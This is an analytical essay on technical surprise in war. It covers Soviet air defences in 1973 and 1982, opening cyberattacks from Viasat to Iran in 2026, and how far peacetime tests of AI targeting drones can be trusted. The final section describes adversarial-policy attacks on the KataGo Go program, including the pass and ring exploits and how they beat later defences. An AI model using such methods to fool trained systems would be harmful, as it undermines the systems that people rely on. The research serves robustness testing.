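The SA-6's radar vehicle, which NATO called Straight Flush, lit up the aircraft with a continuous radio beam, and a receiver in the missile homed on the reflection. Jamming meant to confuse a pulsed radar on the ground has little effect on a receiver in the missile. A continuous beam also has no pulses, so a warning receiver cannot identify it by comparing the gaps between pulses with its library. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) states that Israel had no jamming equipment for the SA-6. American officers suggested a jammer setting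 that might distract the missile's receiver, but Doyle reports that the Israelis decided not to use it because they feared that the missile would home on the jammer instead. Testing this during the war would have been risky.

The missile was also mobile. Weapons and Warfare describes a battery as just five vehicles: three launchers, a loader and the Straight Flush.

Egypt and Syria combined the SA-6 with older weapons. Egypt deployed about 30 SA-2, 20 SA-3 and 10 SA-6 units along and behind the canal, among more than 2,000 guns. The SA-2 could reach above 60,000 feet (18 kilometres). A pilot who dived to escape the missiles came within range of the guns and of the SA-7, a shoulder-fired missile that homes on engine heat. The radars used so many frequency bands that no fighter could carry jammers for all of them.

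The CIA attributes 40 of Israel's 109 aircraft losses in the war to SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 missiles, and 31 to guns. These figures probably understate the missiles' effect, because Israeli combat reports suggest that guns hit many aircraft that were flying low to avoid the missiles.

### The failed strike of 7 October

Israel had planned to destroy the missile batteries before using its aircraft to support ground troops. The surprise attack left its troops in such trouble that the air force had to support them first. On 7 October it began Operation Tagar against Egypt's defences with raids on airfields and guns. Commanders then sent the aircraft north to the Golan before they had attacked any missile batteries.

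Later that day, Israeli aircraft attacked the Syrian batteries in Operation Dugman. According to Military Wiki, the crews relied on outdated photographs and did not find the SA-6 batteries, which had moved. The helicopters that should have jammed Syrian radars were still on the Egyptian front, and troops on the Golan kept calling for air support. The strike destroyed one battery, and Israel lost six F-4 Phantoms, its most capable strike aircraft. Haste and old intelligence explain much of the failure, since even perfect jamming would not have shown the crews where the batteries had gone.

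An American team that visited Israel just after the war recorded seven Phantoms and ten A-4 Skyhawks lost that day, in 465 sorties. Arab defences had hit about one Phantom in four and one Skyhawk in six, counting those that returned damaged. By the morning of 9 October, Israel's ambassador in Washington was reporting 49 aircraft lost, about 14 percent of the 354 combat aircraft that Israel had before the war, according to the CIA.

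Sources disagree about many details. Doyle says ten more Phantoms came back from Dugman heavily damaged, but he also prints the American team's figures, which list only two with major damage on either front that day. He reports as many as 14 strike aircraft lost on the Egyptian front in the first three hours of the war, while the CIA counts 14 there in the first two days. The CIA also counts six Israeli aircraft lost over Egypt on 18 October alone, but the American team found only four losses in that sector between 16 and 24 October. The CIA calls its analysis illustrative rather than precise. The general trend on each front is probably more reliable than any single day's count. In the table, the row for 7 October uses the American team's figures, and the other rows use the CIA's figures or are derived from them.

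| Dates (October 1973) | Front | Aircraft lost | Sorties | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Both (Phantoms and Skyhawks only) | 17 | 465 | 3.7% |
| 6–9 | Egyptian | 32 | 1,897 | 1.7% |
| 10–24 | Egyptian | 19 | About 6,500 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | Syrian | 43 | 1,541 (strikes only) | 2.8% |
| 14–24 | Syrian | 8 | About 290 (strikes only) | 2.8% |

The rates for the two fronts are not directly comparable, because the Egyptian rows include patrols and other flights as well as strikes.

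### How Israel recovered, and where it did not

On the Egyptian front, the loss rate fell by more than four-fifths after 9 October, mainly because the Israeli air force stopped attacking the canal bridges, which Egypt had surrounded with missiles and guns. Pilots also found that they could cope by staying above 10,000 feet (3 kilometres). Most guns could not reach them there, the aircraft's jammers still worked against the older missiles, and pilots had enough warning of an SA-6 launch to turn away. But bombing from that height while dodging missiles was much less accurate. The CIA concludes that the Arab defences did more by disrupting Israeli attacks than by shooting aircraft down.

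Tanks did much of the remaining work of clearing Egypt's missile batteries. After Israeli forces crossed the Suez Canal on 16 October, General Avraham Adan asked for air support against a fortified position and was told that nearby missile batteries made it impossible, so he sent tanks to destroy them. Egypt pulled back some of its other batteries, and Israeli aircraft attacked the position the next day.

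The air force also made smaller changes to its equipment. It used chaff, a later version of Window's metallised strips, and pilots reported that SA-6s followed the chaff instead of the aircraft. Mechanics extended the Skyhawk's tailpipe so that an SA-7 would explode farther from the engine. It is unclear whether Israel solved the SA-6 itself. Israel Defense's *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*, a book review, says that the air force and Israeli industry had cracked its guidance by the end of the war. But Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, told American officials that he had no good answer to it. Both accounts could be right if engineers understood the guidance but hadn't yet built a jammer for it.

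The Israeli air force reduced its losses over Syria mostly by flying less there. By 13 October it had flown about 84 percent of its wartime strike sorties on that front and suffered about 84 percent of its losses there, so each later sortie was roughly as dangerous as before. On 17 October it lost two Skyhawks in nine sorties over Syria and none in 155 over Egypt, and it then almost stopped sending Skyhawks to Syria. By then the Syrian front was stable enough for Israel to manage without them.

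### What Israel did not know and what it underrated

Israel didn't know the details of the SA-6's signals or where the batteries were on 7 October, and until the last hours it didn't know when the war would begin. A monograph from DRDO, India's defence research organisation, attributes the Israeli air force's lack of preparation to poor collection of radar signals before the war.

The missile build-up was no secret. Egypt had essentially completed its defences along the canal by early 1971, and Egypt and Syria received 25 SA-6 battalions in 1972 and 1973. According to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), a study by the Israeli General Staff's historians found that the air force had ignored these changes in its operational plans.

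Israel had also had a warning that its jammers could fail. During earlier fighting along the canal, Time magazine reported that SA-2s had shot down three Phantoms in three weeks. Israeli technicians thought the missiles were using new frequencies that the jammers could not pick up. The pilots had assumed the jammers would protect them and did not turn away in time. Israel could therefore have planned for a missile that defeated its jammers without knowing how the SA-6 worked. The brigade's staff can likewise prepare for the recogniser to fail without knowing which pattern will defeat it.

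The Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile that two men could carry, is a clearer case of a weapon Israel underrated. Its operator steers it through a trailing wire until it hits. In 1967, Israeli tanks had beaten Egyptian infantry with little support, so in 1973 they charged again without infantry of their own. About half of Israel's 293 tanks in Sinai were out of action within 36 hours. Crews soon learned to post a lookout for launches and fire at the operator, who often then lost control of the missile. Commanders put infantry back alongside the tanks. According to the CIA, these measures made the threat manageable within four or five days.

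The Sagger missile's reputation exceeded its effect. The CIA estimates that enemy tanks hit at least 75 percent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the 1973 war. The missile did the most harm when Israeli tactics suited it, and Israel could change those tactics without new equipment.

At sea, Egypt had used its surprise six years before the 1973 war. In 1967, Egyptian boats fired four Styx anti-ship missiles at an Israeli destroyer, hit it with three and sank it. Israel then built fast missile boats with radar-warning receivers and rockets that spread chaff. In 1973, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired about 50 Styx missiles and hit nothing. This is a good example of use-and-lose, because Egypt used its advantage on one ship and gave Israel time to respond.

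### The Bekaa Valley, 9 June 1982

In 1981, Syria moved anti-aircraft missiles into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon. By June 1982 it had 19 batteries there, 15 of them SA-6s. Movement had helped to save the batteries in 1973, and Soviet doctrine recommended moving mobile batteries regularly and building dummy sites, but the Syrian crews did little of either.

Israel had been preparing since the 1973 war. Its reconnaissance drones watched the valley, and other aircraft recorded the radars' signals. The plan was originally called Mole 3, and doc.surf's *operation mole cricket 19* says the number rose to 19 as Israel detected more batteries.

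Israel invaded Lebanon on 6 June and attacked the batteries on 9 June, at 14:00 according to *Airpower in 20th Century*. Accounts differ on details but broadly agree on the sequence. Israel first sent decoy drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the drones, which revealed each radar's position and frequency and left some launchers empty. Israel then jammed the radars, and Phantoms fired missiles that home in on radar signals. A crew could escape these missiles by switching off its radar, but then it could not guide its own. More aircraft followed with bombs to destroy the launchers and vehicles.

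Syria sent up about 100 fighters to protect the batteries. Their pilots relied on ground controllers to find the enemy. A Syrian account in The National Interest's *How Israeli F-15s and F-16s Decimated the Syrian Air Force 88-13* describes heavy jamming of both the radars and the radio links to those controllers. Israeli pilots received a current picture of the battle from their command network. Stephens (2018), in *On Target*, calls the operation the prototype of networked air war.

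Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) says that Israel destroyed all 19 batteries without losing an aircraft. Sierra Hotel's *Bekaa Valley Turkey Shoot* says it destroyed 17 in about two hours. Estimates of Syrian aircraft shot down range from just over 80 to about 90. Sierra Hotel places all 90 in the same two hours, but fighting continued until a ceasefire on 11 June, so the higher totals probably combine several days. Weapons and Warfare counts one Israeli Skyhawk lost in more than 1,000 combat sorties. The Soviet military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* claimed that Israel lost more than 60 aircraft, but few other sources support that figure.

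The destruction of the batteries is better evidence for the effect of surprise than the air battle. In 1973, when Israel was taken by surprise, its pilots still shot down about 56 Arab aircraft for each one they lost in air combat, so they would probably have won easily in 1982 without the jamming. But they had failed to break Syria's missile defences in 1973, and in 1982 they did so in an afternoon.

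### Comparing the two surprises

| | Israel, October 1973 | Syria, June 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of preparation by the attacker | Six after the defeat of 1967; one or two with the SA-6 | Nearly nine after the 1973 war; about one watching batteries in the valley |
| What the attacker concealed | Details of the SA-6's signals, the batteries' latest positions, the date of the attack | How much it knew about the radars, and how it would combine decoys, jamming and strikes |
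| Share of the force affected | About 27% of Phantoms and 16% of Skyhawks hit on 7 October; limits on almost all close support | 17 to 19 of the 19 batteries in the valley; more than 80 fighters |
| Time to recover | Four days to cut losses over Egypt; more than ten to fly freely near the canal; never against Syria's batteries | No recovery by the ceasefire two days later |
| Effect on the outcome | Helped Egypt to cross the canal and stay there; Israel had the military advantage by the end | Gave Israel control of the air over the valley; did not settle the war on the ground |

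Comparing the recovery times requires some care because the 1982 fighting stopped so soon. If a ceasefire had ended the 1973 war after two days, Israel would not have recovered from its failed strike and heavy losses either. Syria's position in 1982 was still much worse than Israel's in 1973. Israel had most of its aircraft left, and their pilots could try different tactics the next morning. Syria had to replace destroyed radars and launchers before their crews could apply anything they had learned.

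The brigade could end up in Syria's position even if the enemy never fires at its drones. Each attack drone flies only once, so if the brigade launches all 600 in the first hour and they fly past the tanks, it will have none left to load with a recogniser retrained a few days later. Israel's experience in 1973 suggests launching a few first and keeping the rest until someone has seen whether those hit.

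Finkel (2011), in *On Flexibility*, argues that armies rely too much on predicting the next surprise, which generally doesn't work. He thinks they should prepare to recover from surprise instead. The 1973 war partly supports him. Within days, Israeli captains and majors worked out new ways of attacking, and tanks opened the way for aircraft that could not do it themselves. Both responses depended on skilled people and on other weapons that did not share the aircraft's weakness. A brigade that has given up its anti-tank guns to pay for drones would have less to fall back on. Prediction still had some value, though, because better intelligence on the batteries' locations might have saved the strike of 7 October.

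Neither surprise decided its war. The CIA judged that electronic warfare made no major difference to the outcome in 1973, although more than 2,500 Israelis died in the fighting and the air force's losses affected the war cabinet's decisions. *October 12, 1973*, a study of the cabinet's deliberations that day, lists the falling number of aircraft among the assumptions behind those decisions. Stephens notes that the 1982 ground war ended badly for everyone involved, including Israel.

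### What two famous cases can support

These wars are well known because their surprises were spectacular. The main reason to be cautious about generalizing from them is that failed surprises are seldom recorded. If Israel's existing jammers had worked against the SA-6, few people would remember the missile as a surprise. A state that discovers its secret weapon doesn't work also has good reason to keep quiet about it.

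If historians write about successful surprises more often than failed ones, readers can badly overestimate how often surprises succeed. Suppose states prepare 20 technical surprises, of which 4 work and 16 fail. If historians write about 3 of the successes and 2 of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 60 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. Reading more histories of the same kind would not correct the error.

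The two cases are also far from independent, since both involved Israel, Syria and much of the same Soviet equipment. The better-trained side recovered in 1973 and won the air battle in 1982, so the effect of surprise is hard to separate from the effect of skill. The outcome might be quite different with a less capable attacker, or with a victim that had moved its batteries every night.

The brigade's staff can still use these wars to choose scenarios for an exercise. They can reasonably rehearse losing nearly all of one type of system in an afternoon, as Syria did, or working around an unsolved weakness for ten days, as Israel did. But they can't use either war to estimate the chance that their neighbour's pattern will work.

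## How recent wars opened with attacks on sensors, communications and air defences

Israel's attack in the Bekaa Valley relied on jammers, decoys and missiles. Since 2022, attackers have also broken into computer networks in the first hours of a campaign, to stop the other side from detecting attacks, communicating or firing. Russia did this in Ukraine, and the United States says it did so in Iran in June 2025, in Venezuela in January 2026 and in Iran again that February. These cases are closer to the brigade's problem than the wars of 1973 and 1982, because the attackers targeted software as well as radars. The American operations are also harder to check, because most of what outsiders know about them comes from American officials.

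### How one intrusion disabled tens of thousands of modems

In 2022 the American company Viasat owned KA-SAT, a satellite that supplies broadband across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* (2022) puts the first sign of trouble at 03:02 UTC on 24 February, just after 5 a.m. in Kyiv, as the Russian invasion was beginning. Modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. About an hour later, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes. Tens of thousands eventually disappeared and did not try to reconnect.

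The intruder had come in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff reach a company's internal network from outside, and then moved to the part of the network that controls customers' modems. From there the intruder sent ordinary management commands to a great many modems at once, overwriting key data in their memory. Viasat's overview gives no date for the break-in, so the intruder may have had access for months or only hours.

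According to Viasat, the attackers needed no zero-day in the modems for the final step, because the modems accepted normal commands sent from the right place. The company also found no sign that anyone had tampered with its software or update process. A digital signature on the update file, which protects the invented drones against tampering in transit, would therefore not have stopped this attack. The brigade's staff should list every remote command their drones accept, as well as the updates.

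The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine. It affected several thousand customers there and tens of thousands elsewhere. The journalist Andrea Valentino reports in *Aerospace America* that the wind-turbine maker Enercon lost remote control of a fifth of the turbines it operated in Germany, probably as an unintended side effect. Valentino also says that Ukrainian military sites lost their connections, whereas Viasat says that the government users it served directly were unaffected. Both may be right if some units had bought the ordinary consumer service. Neither account gives the number of units that lost contact, so the military effect is hard to judge.

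Viasat says it largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days. Customers with dead modems waited longer. A factory reset could have revived the modems, but the company found it quicker to send new ones and had shipped nearly 30,000 when it published its overview that March. Physically moving equipment was the slow part of the repair, as it would be for a brigade that had to reload 600 drones.

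Outside researchers linked the attack to Russia fairly quickly. The security firm SentinelOne identified a data-wiping program, AcidRain, and found with medium confidence that it resembled earlier malware that the FBI had attributed to Russia, according to Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack*. The European Union formally blamed Russia in May 2022. But nine months after the attack, investigators still disagreed about how it had worked. Ruben Santamarta, an independent researcher, took apart one of the disabled modems, found only meaningless data in its main memory and concluded that the attackers had installed a wiper. Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University told Valentino that there was no empirical evidence for Viasat's account of a flood of traffic. Santamarta thought the flood might have been meant to distract the engineers. Specialists with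 a damaged modem to examine could not settle this in nine months, so a drone operator is unlikely to work out on the first morning of a war why the drones are failing.

### Ukraine's air defences in the first three days

While the modems were failing, Russia attacked Ukraine's air defences. *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* (Bronk, Reynolds and Watling, 2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, describes the campaign. Russian jammers and flying decoys disrupted Ukraine's S-300 and Buk missile systems, most severely north of Kyiv, where Russian troops were advancing. Missiles damaged or destroyed early-warning radars across the country and several anti-aircraft sites in the south. *Electronic Warfare in Ukraine*, from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, calls the invasion force Russia's largest combat deployment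 of electronic warfare to date.

For the first few days, Ukraine's outnumbered fighter pilots had to defend most of the country and suffered heavy losses. Russian aircraft flew about 140 sorties a day, as far as 300 kilometres into Ukraine, and attacked more than 100 radars, bases, depots and missile positions in three days. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, another RUSI report, estimates that Ukraine intercepted only 12 to 18 percent of Russian cruise missiles in this phase and 40 to 60 percent in the next.

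To map its targets, Russia had watched Ukraine from space in detail since mid-2021, and from early February its reconnaissance aircraft flew along the border two to four times a day. The resulting target list worked for targets that stayed in place. In the first 48 hours, Russia attacked about 75 percent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 percent of the mobile ones. Ukraine had begun to disperse its ammunition a week before the invasion, and it moved aircraft and missile launchers hours before. Russian planners were slow to adjust. When they spotted a launcher in a new place, they apparently added that position to the list without deleting the old one, and the strike often arrived too late. Some missiles hit sites that the Ukrainian military had left years earlier.

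Dispersal left the launchers out of position, and Russian strikes had disrupted their headquarters. For about 24 hours, many launchers were intact but uncoordinated and could do little more than ambush aircraft that came within range. On the second and third days, crews reset jammed radars, repaired damaged ones and moved to new positions. By the first week of March, Ukrainian missiles had made medium and high altitudes too dangerous for Russian strike aircraft. When the aircraft flew low instead, shoulder-fired missiles shot down at least eight in a week. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) attributes the Russian air force's limited effect on the ground war to its failure to finish suppressing or destroying these defences.

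Ukraine recovered partly because Russia eased its jamming. The jamming had also disrupted Russia's own ground troops, many of whom had no encryption keys and too few trained radio operators, so Russia cut it back sharply after two days. Three days is therefore a poor estimate of how long a force needs to overcome sustained jamming.

Out-of-date knowledge hurt Russia too. Ukraine had replaced some Soviet radars with a modernised type that could follow 300 targets at 360 kilometres, up from 32 at 150 kilometres. According to Zabrodskyi, the Russian air force had not fully appreciated these improvements, so it made mistakes in its electronic attacks. The neighbour in the invented case runs the same risk with a pattern that it tested on a two-year-old drone.

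Ukraine restored communications by replacing systems as well as repairing them. On 26 February Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked SpaceX for Starlink, its satellite internet service, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Starlink had its own satellites, modems and control network, so access to Viasat's network did not help attackers disrupt it, whereas additional Viasat modems would have had the same weakness as the existing ones.

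These accounts rely heavily on Ukrainian sources. Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general, and Bronk and colleagues interviewed only Ukrainians. They cross-checked the interviews and examined captured Russian weapons, but left out details of Ukrainian losses for security reasons. Their fieldwork still corrected a serious mistake. In the first week of the war, Bronk and other analysts had tried to explain why the Russian air force seemed to be absent, when it was flying about 140 sorties a day. Experts misread the opening of that war even with thousands of people filming it, which is a good reason to treat early accounts of the 2026 operations as provisional.

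### Iran, June 2025

Israel opened its 12-day war with Iran on 13 June 2025. Israeli officials said that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled explosive drones and other weapons into Iran long before and used them that night against air defences and missile launchers, while aircraft attacked from outside. Mossad released video of some of the strikes, but Israel is the main source for claims about how they were prepared and how much damage the hidden weapons did. The hidden drones lost much of their value once the first ones had flown, because Iran, whose defences had been built to watch its borders, then knew to search its own warehouses and lorries for more.

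Nine days later, American bombers struck the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. The public learned of a cyberattack on Iran's air defences only the following year, from The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026). Several unnamed American officials said Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations in computer networks, had attacked a separate military system connected to the three sites, and that this helped stop Iran from firing missiles at the aircraft.

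The officials described the target as an "aim point", meaning a mapped node on a network, such as a router or a server. Using intelligence from the National Security Agency, the operators had found one they could attack without breaking into the systems inside the fortified sites. One official said that military systems often depend on a chain of components that must all work, so a weakness in any of them can disrupt the whole system. The invented drones also depend on such a chain. An enemy that cannot get into a drone might get into the server that supplies its maps or the equipment that charges its batteries.

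Nobody has independently confirmed this account. The officials would not say what kind of device they had attacked, and Cyber Command said only that it was proud to have supported the operation. Even if the attack worked as described, it is unclear how much it contributed. Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences for nine days, the bombers were designed to avoid radar, and Space Force jamming units also supported them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*. Iran might have fired few or no missiles even without the cyberattack. The effect also had to last only briefly, because the bombers hit all three sites in less than half an hour.

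### Venezuela and Iran in early 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas during Operation Absolute Resolve. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that day that Cyber Command and others had begun "layering different effects" as the helicopters approached (DefenseScoop, 2026). Officials say cyber operations cut power in the capital and disrupted air-defence radar and handheld radios.

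Part of that disruption may have come from other weapons. The force of about 150 aircraft included Growlers, which specialise in jamming, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*. President Trump credited a secret weapon he called "The Discombobulator", but officials who testified to a Senate subcommittee five days later declined to discuss specific capabilities in public. One of them, Brigadier General Ryan Messer, said the Joint Staff had spent six months building a cell to plan cyber, jamming and similar operations alongside ordinary strikes. The officials have not said publicly how they cut the power or how long they meant the effects to last. Venezuela's energy infrastructure was already in critical decay, as RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* points out, so a blackout in Caracas is weaker evidence of the attacker's skill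 than one in a country with a sound grid.

Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the war on Iran, began on 28 February. According to the official transcript of a press briefing two days later, Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command were the "first movers", disrupting communications and sensor networks ahead of a wave of more than 100 aircraft. He said this left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate, or respond effectively". He also said that planning had taken months, and in some cases years, and that the two commands were still adding to the disruption about 57 hours into the war.

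Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) notes that the acknowledgement lacked detail. Caine named no network, weapon or measure of success. Parts of the same briefing are also hard to reconcile with his claim. He reported that American and partner forces had already intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles and that attack drones remained a persistent threat, so Iran could evidently still launch many weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, honoured four Americans killed. The claim may hold for Iran's air defences, since American aircraft gained local control of the air, but even there the effect was incomplete or did not last. In April, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), Senator Jack Reed spoke of the rescue of the crew of an F-15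 shot down in Iran earlier that month.

Outside observers could see some effects but could not tell what caused them. Iran's internet traffic fell to about 1 percent of its normal level, and CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* says it is unclear whether Iran, the United States or Israel was responsible. Iran had its own reasons to cut the connection, such as keeping its citizens from organising.

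Israel's preparations are the best described in this war. RUSI reports that Israel already had access to Iranian security and traffic cameras, and that someone disrupted mobile-phone towers near Ayatollah Khamenei on the day of the strike that killed him so that his guards would not receive warnings. The cameras are an example of access that an intruder can use quietly for a long time and then use for a different purpose when war begins.

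American officials may have reasons to talk up these successes. Senator Mike Rounds suggested to them that public curiosity about the Venezuelan operation could help them recruit. The officials have also revealed the results while hiding the methods, which is how Holmes and Mahnken would expect a state to advertise a capability it wants to use again. Reed said the committee had received closed briefings on the cyber activity in Midnight Hammer and Absolute Resolve, so better evidence probably exists but is secret.

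| Opening attack | What the attacker hit | Known preparation | How long the effect lasted | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems | Access to the network that controls the modems | Several days for the network; longer for dead modems | Viasat and outside investigators, who disagree on the method |
| Ukraine, February 2022 | Radars and anti-aircraft missile systems | Months of mapping | About three days | Bronk and colleagues and Zabrodskyi, mostly from Ukrainian sources |
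| Iran, 13 June 2025 | Air defences and missile launchers | Drones smuggled in beforehand | Undisclosed | Israeli officials; details unconfirmed |
| Iran, 22 June 2025 | A military system connected to the nuclear sites | Mapping of the network | Undisclosed; the raid needed less than half an hour | Unnamed US officials; unconfirmed |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Power, radar and handheld radios | Six months of work on a planning cell | Undisclosed | US officials; method unconfirmed |
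| Iran, February 2026 | Communications and sensor networks | Months to years of planning | Still under way after 57 hours, according to Caine | US officials; unconfirmed |

### Whether cyberattacks matter most at the start

In a RUSI analysis from the first days of the 2026 war, Louise Marie Hurel wrote that cyber effects in Ukraine and Venezuela seemed to matter most at the start of a campaign, when the attacker has more control over conditions and gains most from disrupting the other side's coordination. She left open whether Iran would fit this pattern.

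A plausible reason for the pattern is that attackers prepare cyber capabilities against peacetime networks, which war quickly changes. According to CSIS, a high-grade destructive cyber capability takes months or longer to prepare and must closely match its target. Once war begins, the victim moves equipment, shuts down systems and switches to other links, and bombs destroy some of the rest. The attacker's knowledge then goes out of date within days, much as Russia's target list did, while preparing a replacement capability still takes months.

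This explanation only partly fits Ukraine, whose defences recovered in part because Russia reduced its own jamming. It may not fit Epic Fury at all. If Caine was right that the effects were still building after 57 hours, a well-prepared attacker can sustain its attack for longer than Russia did. The United States also says it attacked Iranian military networks twice in just over eight months. If both claims are true, the first attack did not use up its options. Iran may never have found the weakness used in the first attack, which would mean the exploit had high stealth, or the United States may have had several exploits.

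Erica Lonergan, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were "ideal use cases" for cyber operations in support of conventional ones. She expects more of them, but would not use these two to predict what would happen against an adversary like China. Her caution seems right, because the United States had overwhelming forces in both cases, chose when to attack, and had years to study Iran. Public accounts may also leave out failures, since no general would have mentioned a failed attempt against some other network at a press conference.

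One detail in The Record's account points slightly the other way. An official there listed Iran with China, Russia and North Korea as the adversaries whose systems are hardest to get into, and the operators apparently succeeded by bypassing the parts that were hardest to penetrate. China presumably has connected systems too, but the Iranian case cannot show whether the United States could find a usable weakness in one.

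Lonergan was discussing China as the victim of an American attack, but a defender needs to know how well its own networks would hold up. A small country next to a strong and patient neighbour may have more in common with Iran than with China. For such a country, the American cases are a fair warning, even if officials have exaggerated them. Ukraine is more useful for planning because researchers have described both the damage and the recovery. The brigade could reasonably rehearse a first day on which its headquarters cannot coordinate its units, then two days with patchy radar and satellite links. It should also rehearse a longer version in which the jamming doesn't stop.

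The timing model leaves out the risk that an exploit's owner loses the ability to launch it, even if the victim never discovers the weakness. CSIS considered whether Iran was saving a high-grade cyber capability for the right moment, but thought it more likely that the war had weakened Iran's ability to attack. Air strikes may have destroyed the equipment its hackers needed, the internet shutdown may have cut them off, and Israel said it had bombed their headquarters. A state that expects to be struck first therefore has good reason to use such an exploit immediately. This applies much less to the neighbour's pattern, which needs no network once it is painted on the tanks.

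### No public case yet against a trained model

The published accounts of how these wars opened describe attacks on modems, networks, radars, radios, phone towers and power supplies. None shows that an exploit held in reserve was used against a trained model. Caine's phrase "sensor networks" could include software that classifies what a sensor detects, but nothing he or other officials have said suggests they meant this.

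Most of these wars offered little opportunity for such an exploit. The Ukrainian defences that Russia attacked in 2022 relied on radars and human crews. In the American operations, the side with the most military AI was the attacker, and nothing published suggests that Venezuela's air defences depended on trained models. The absence of a case there is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a force that does depend on them.

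Iran in 2026 is a better test, because it was fighting an opponent that used AI to help choose targets. The first strikes killed its supreme leader, so with that much at stake the government should have used any exploit that still worked. CSIS's list of Iranian operations in the early part of the war includes wiping a medical company's data, defacing websites and using security cameras to support attacks, but nothing aimed at a trained model. This is only modest evidence that Iran had no working exploit of this kind or could not deliver it, because the United States would have little reason to announce that someone had fooled its targeting software, and the software's users might not have noticed. The brigade can infer almost nothing from it about Russia or China, neither of which has fought a war against American systems of this kind with its own survival at stake.

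## Working out what peacetime tests can and cannot show

No public case shows what an exploit held in reserve does to a trained model in war, so the brigade has to judge its drones mainly by peacetime tests. Those tests are evidence of how the drones would perform against an enemy only if someone in the tests was trying hard to beat them.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

The invented drones miss 6 percent of tanks overall. Suppose they have never missed one standing in the open in clear daylight, in 3,000 trials. (All figures for the brigade's tests are invented.) If the true chance of a miss is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

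(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials without a miss, the upper bound on the drones' miss rate is 0.1 percent. If they missed more often than that, a run this long without a miss would happen less than one time in 20.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the brigade flew 100 trials a day for 30 days, the light on each day may have affected all 100 flights in the same way. In the worst case, the record is equivalent to only about 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10 percent.

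It also assumes that later flights resemble the trials, and an enemy will try to make them different. Suppose something close to the neighbour's pattern appears by chance on one vehicle in ten million. Then 3,000 trials have a 0.03 percent chance of including it, and 30,000 have a 0.3 percent chance. A recogniser that fails whenever the pattern appears would almost certainly get through the trials without a failure. The bound of 0.1 percent would still be correct for unpainted tanks, but it would not apply to the painted ones the neighbour uses to invade.

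Even without an enemy, testers can generalise from their results less confidently for AI weapons than for conventional ones. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that this is because AI weapons do very complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings, so the range of scenarios to test is immense, if not infinite. An enemy makes this worse by looking for the scenarios that the testers left out. Testers need to look for them too, and researchers who study the board game Go have shown how much difference that makes.

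### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary was therefore learning to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but did not use the numbers inside it.

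The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

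A tester who stopped there would have reported a successful repair. Wang and colleagues ran the same training again, against the repaired program, and got an adversary that lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. With 4,096 steps of search before each move, KataGo plays much better than any human, and both the new adversary and the earlier one lost to human amateurs. But at that setting the new adversary won 95.7 percent of games against the repaired version and 97.3 percent against the original. At ten million steps a move, far more than most users could run, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

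KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before losing the ring. A drone may likewise report high confidence in its targets when someone has fooled it. Years of ordinary play had also failed to reveal the weaknesses that a dedicated attacker found. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

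### What happened to the later defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary won steadily less often and eventually lost all 50 games of one test. After more training against the improved KataGo, however, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 steps, still by capturing rings.

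Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developers' own training, which had by then run for longer. A ring attack won 65 percent of games against the best network of December 2023, and a second adversary exploited an unrelated weakness that made KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. The developers added both attacks to the training, but another ring attack won 56 percent of games against the network of May 2024, even at 65,536 steps.

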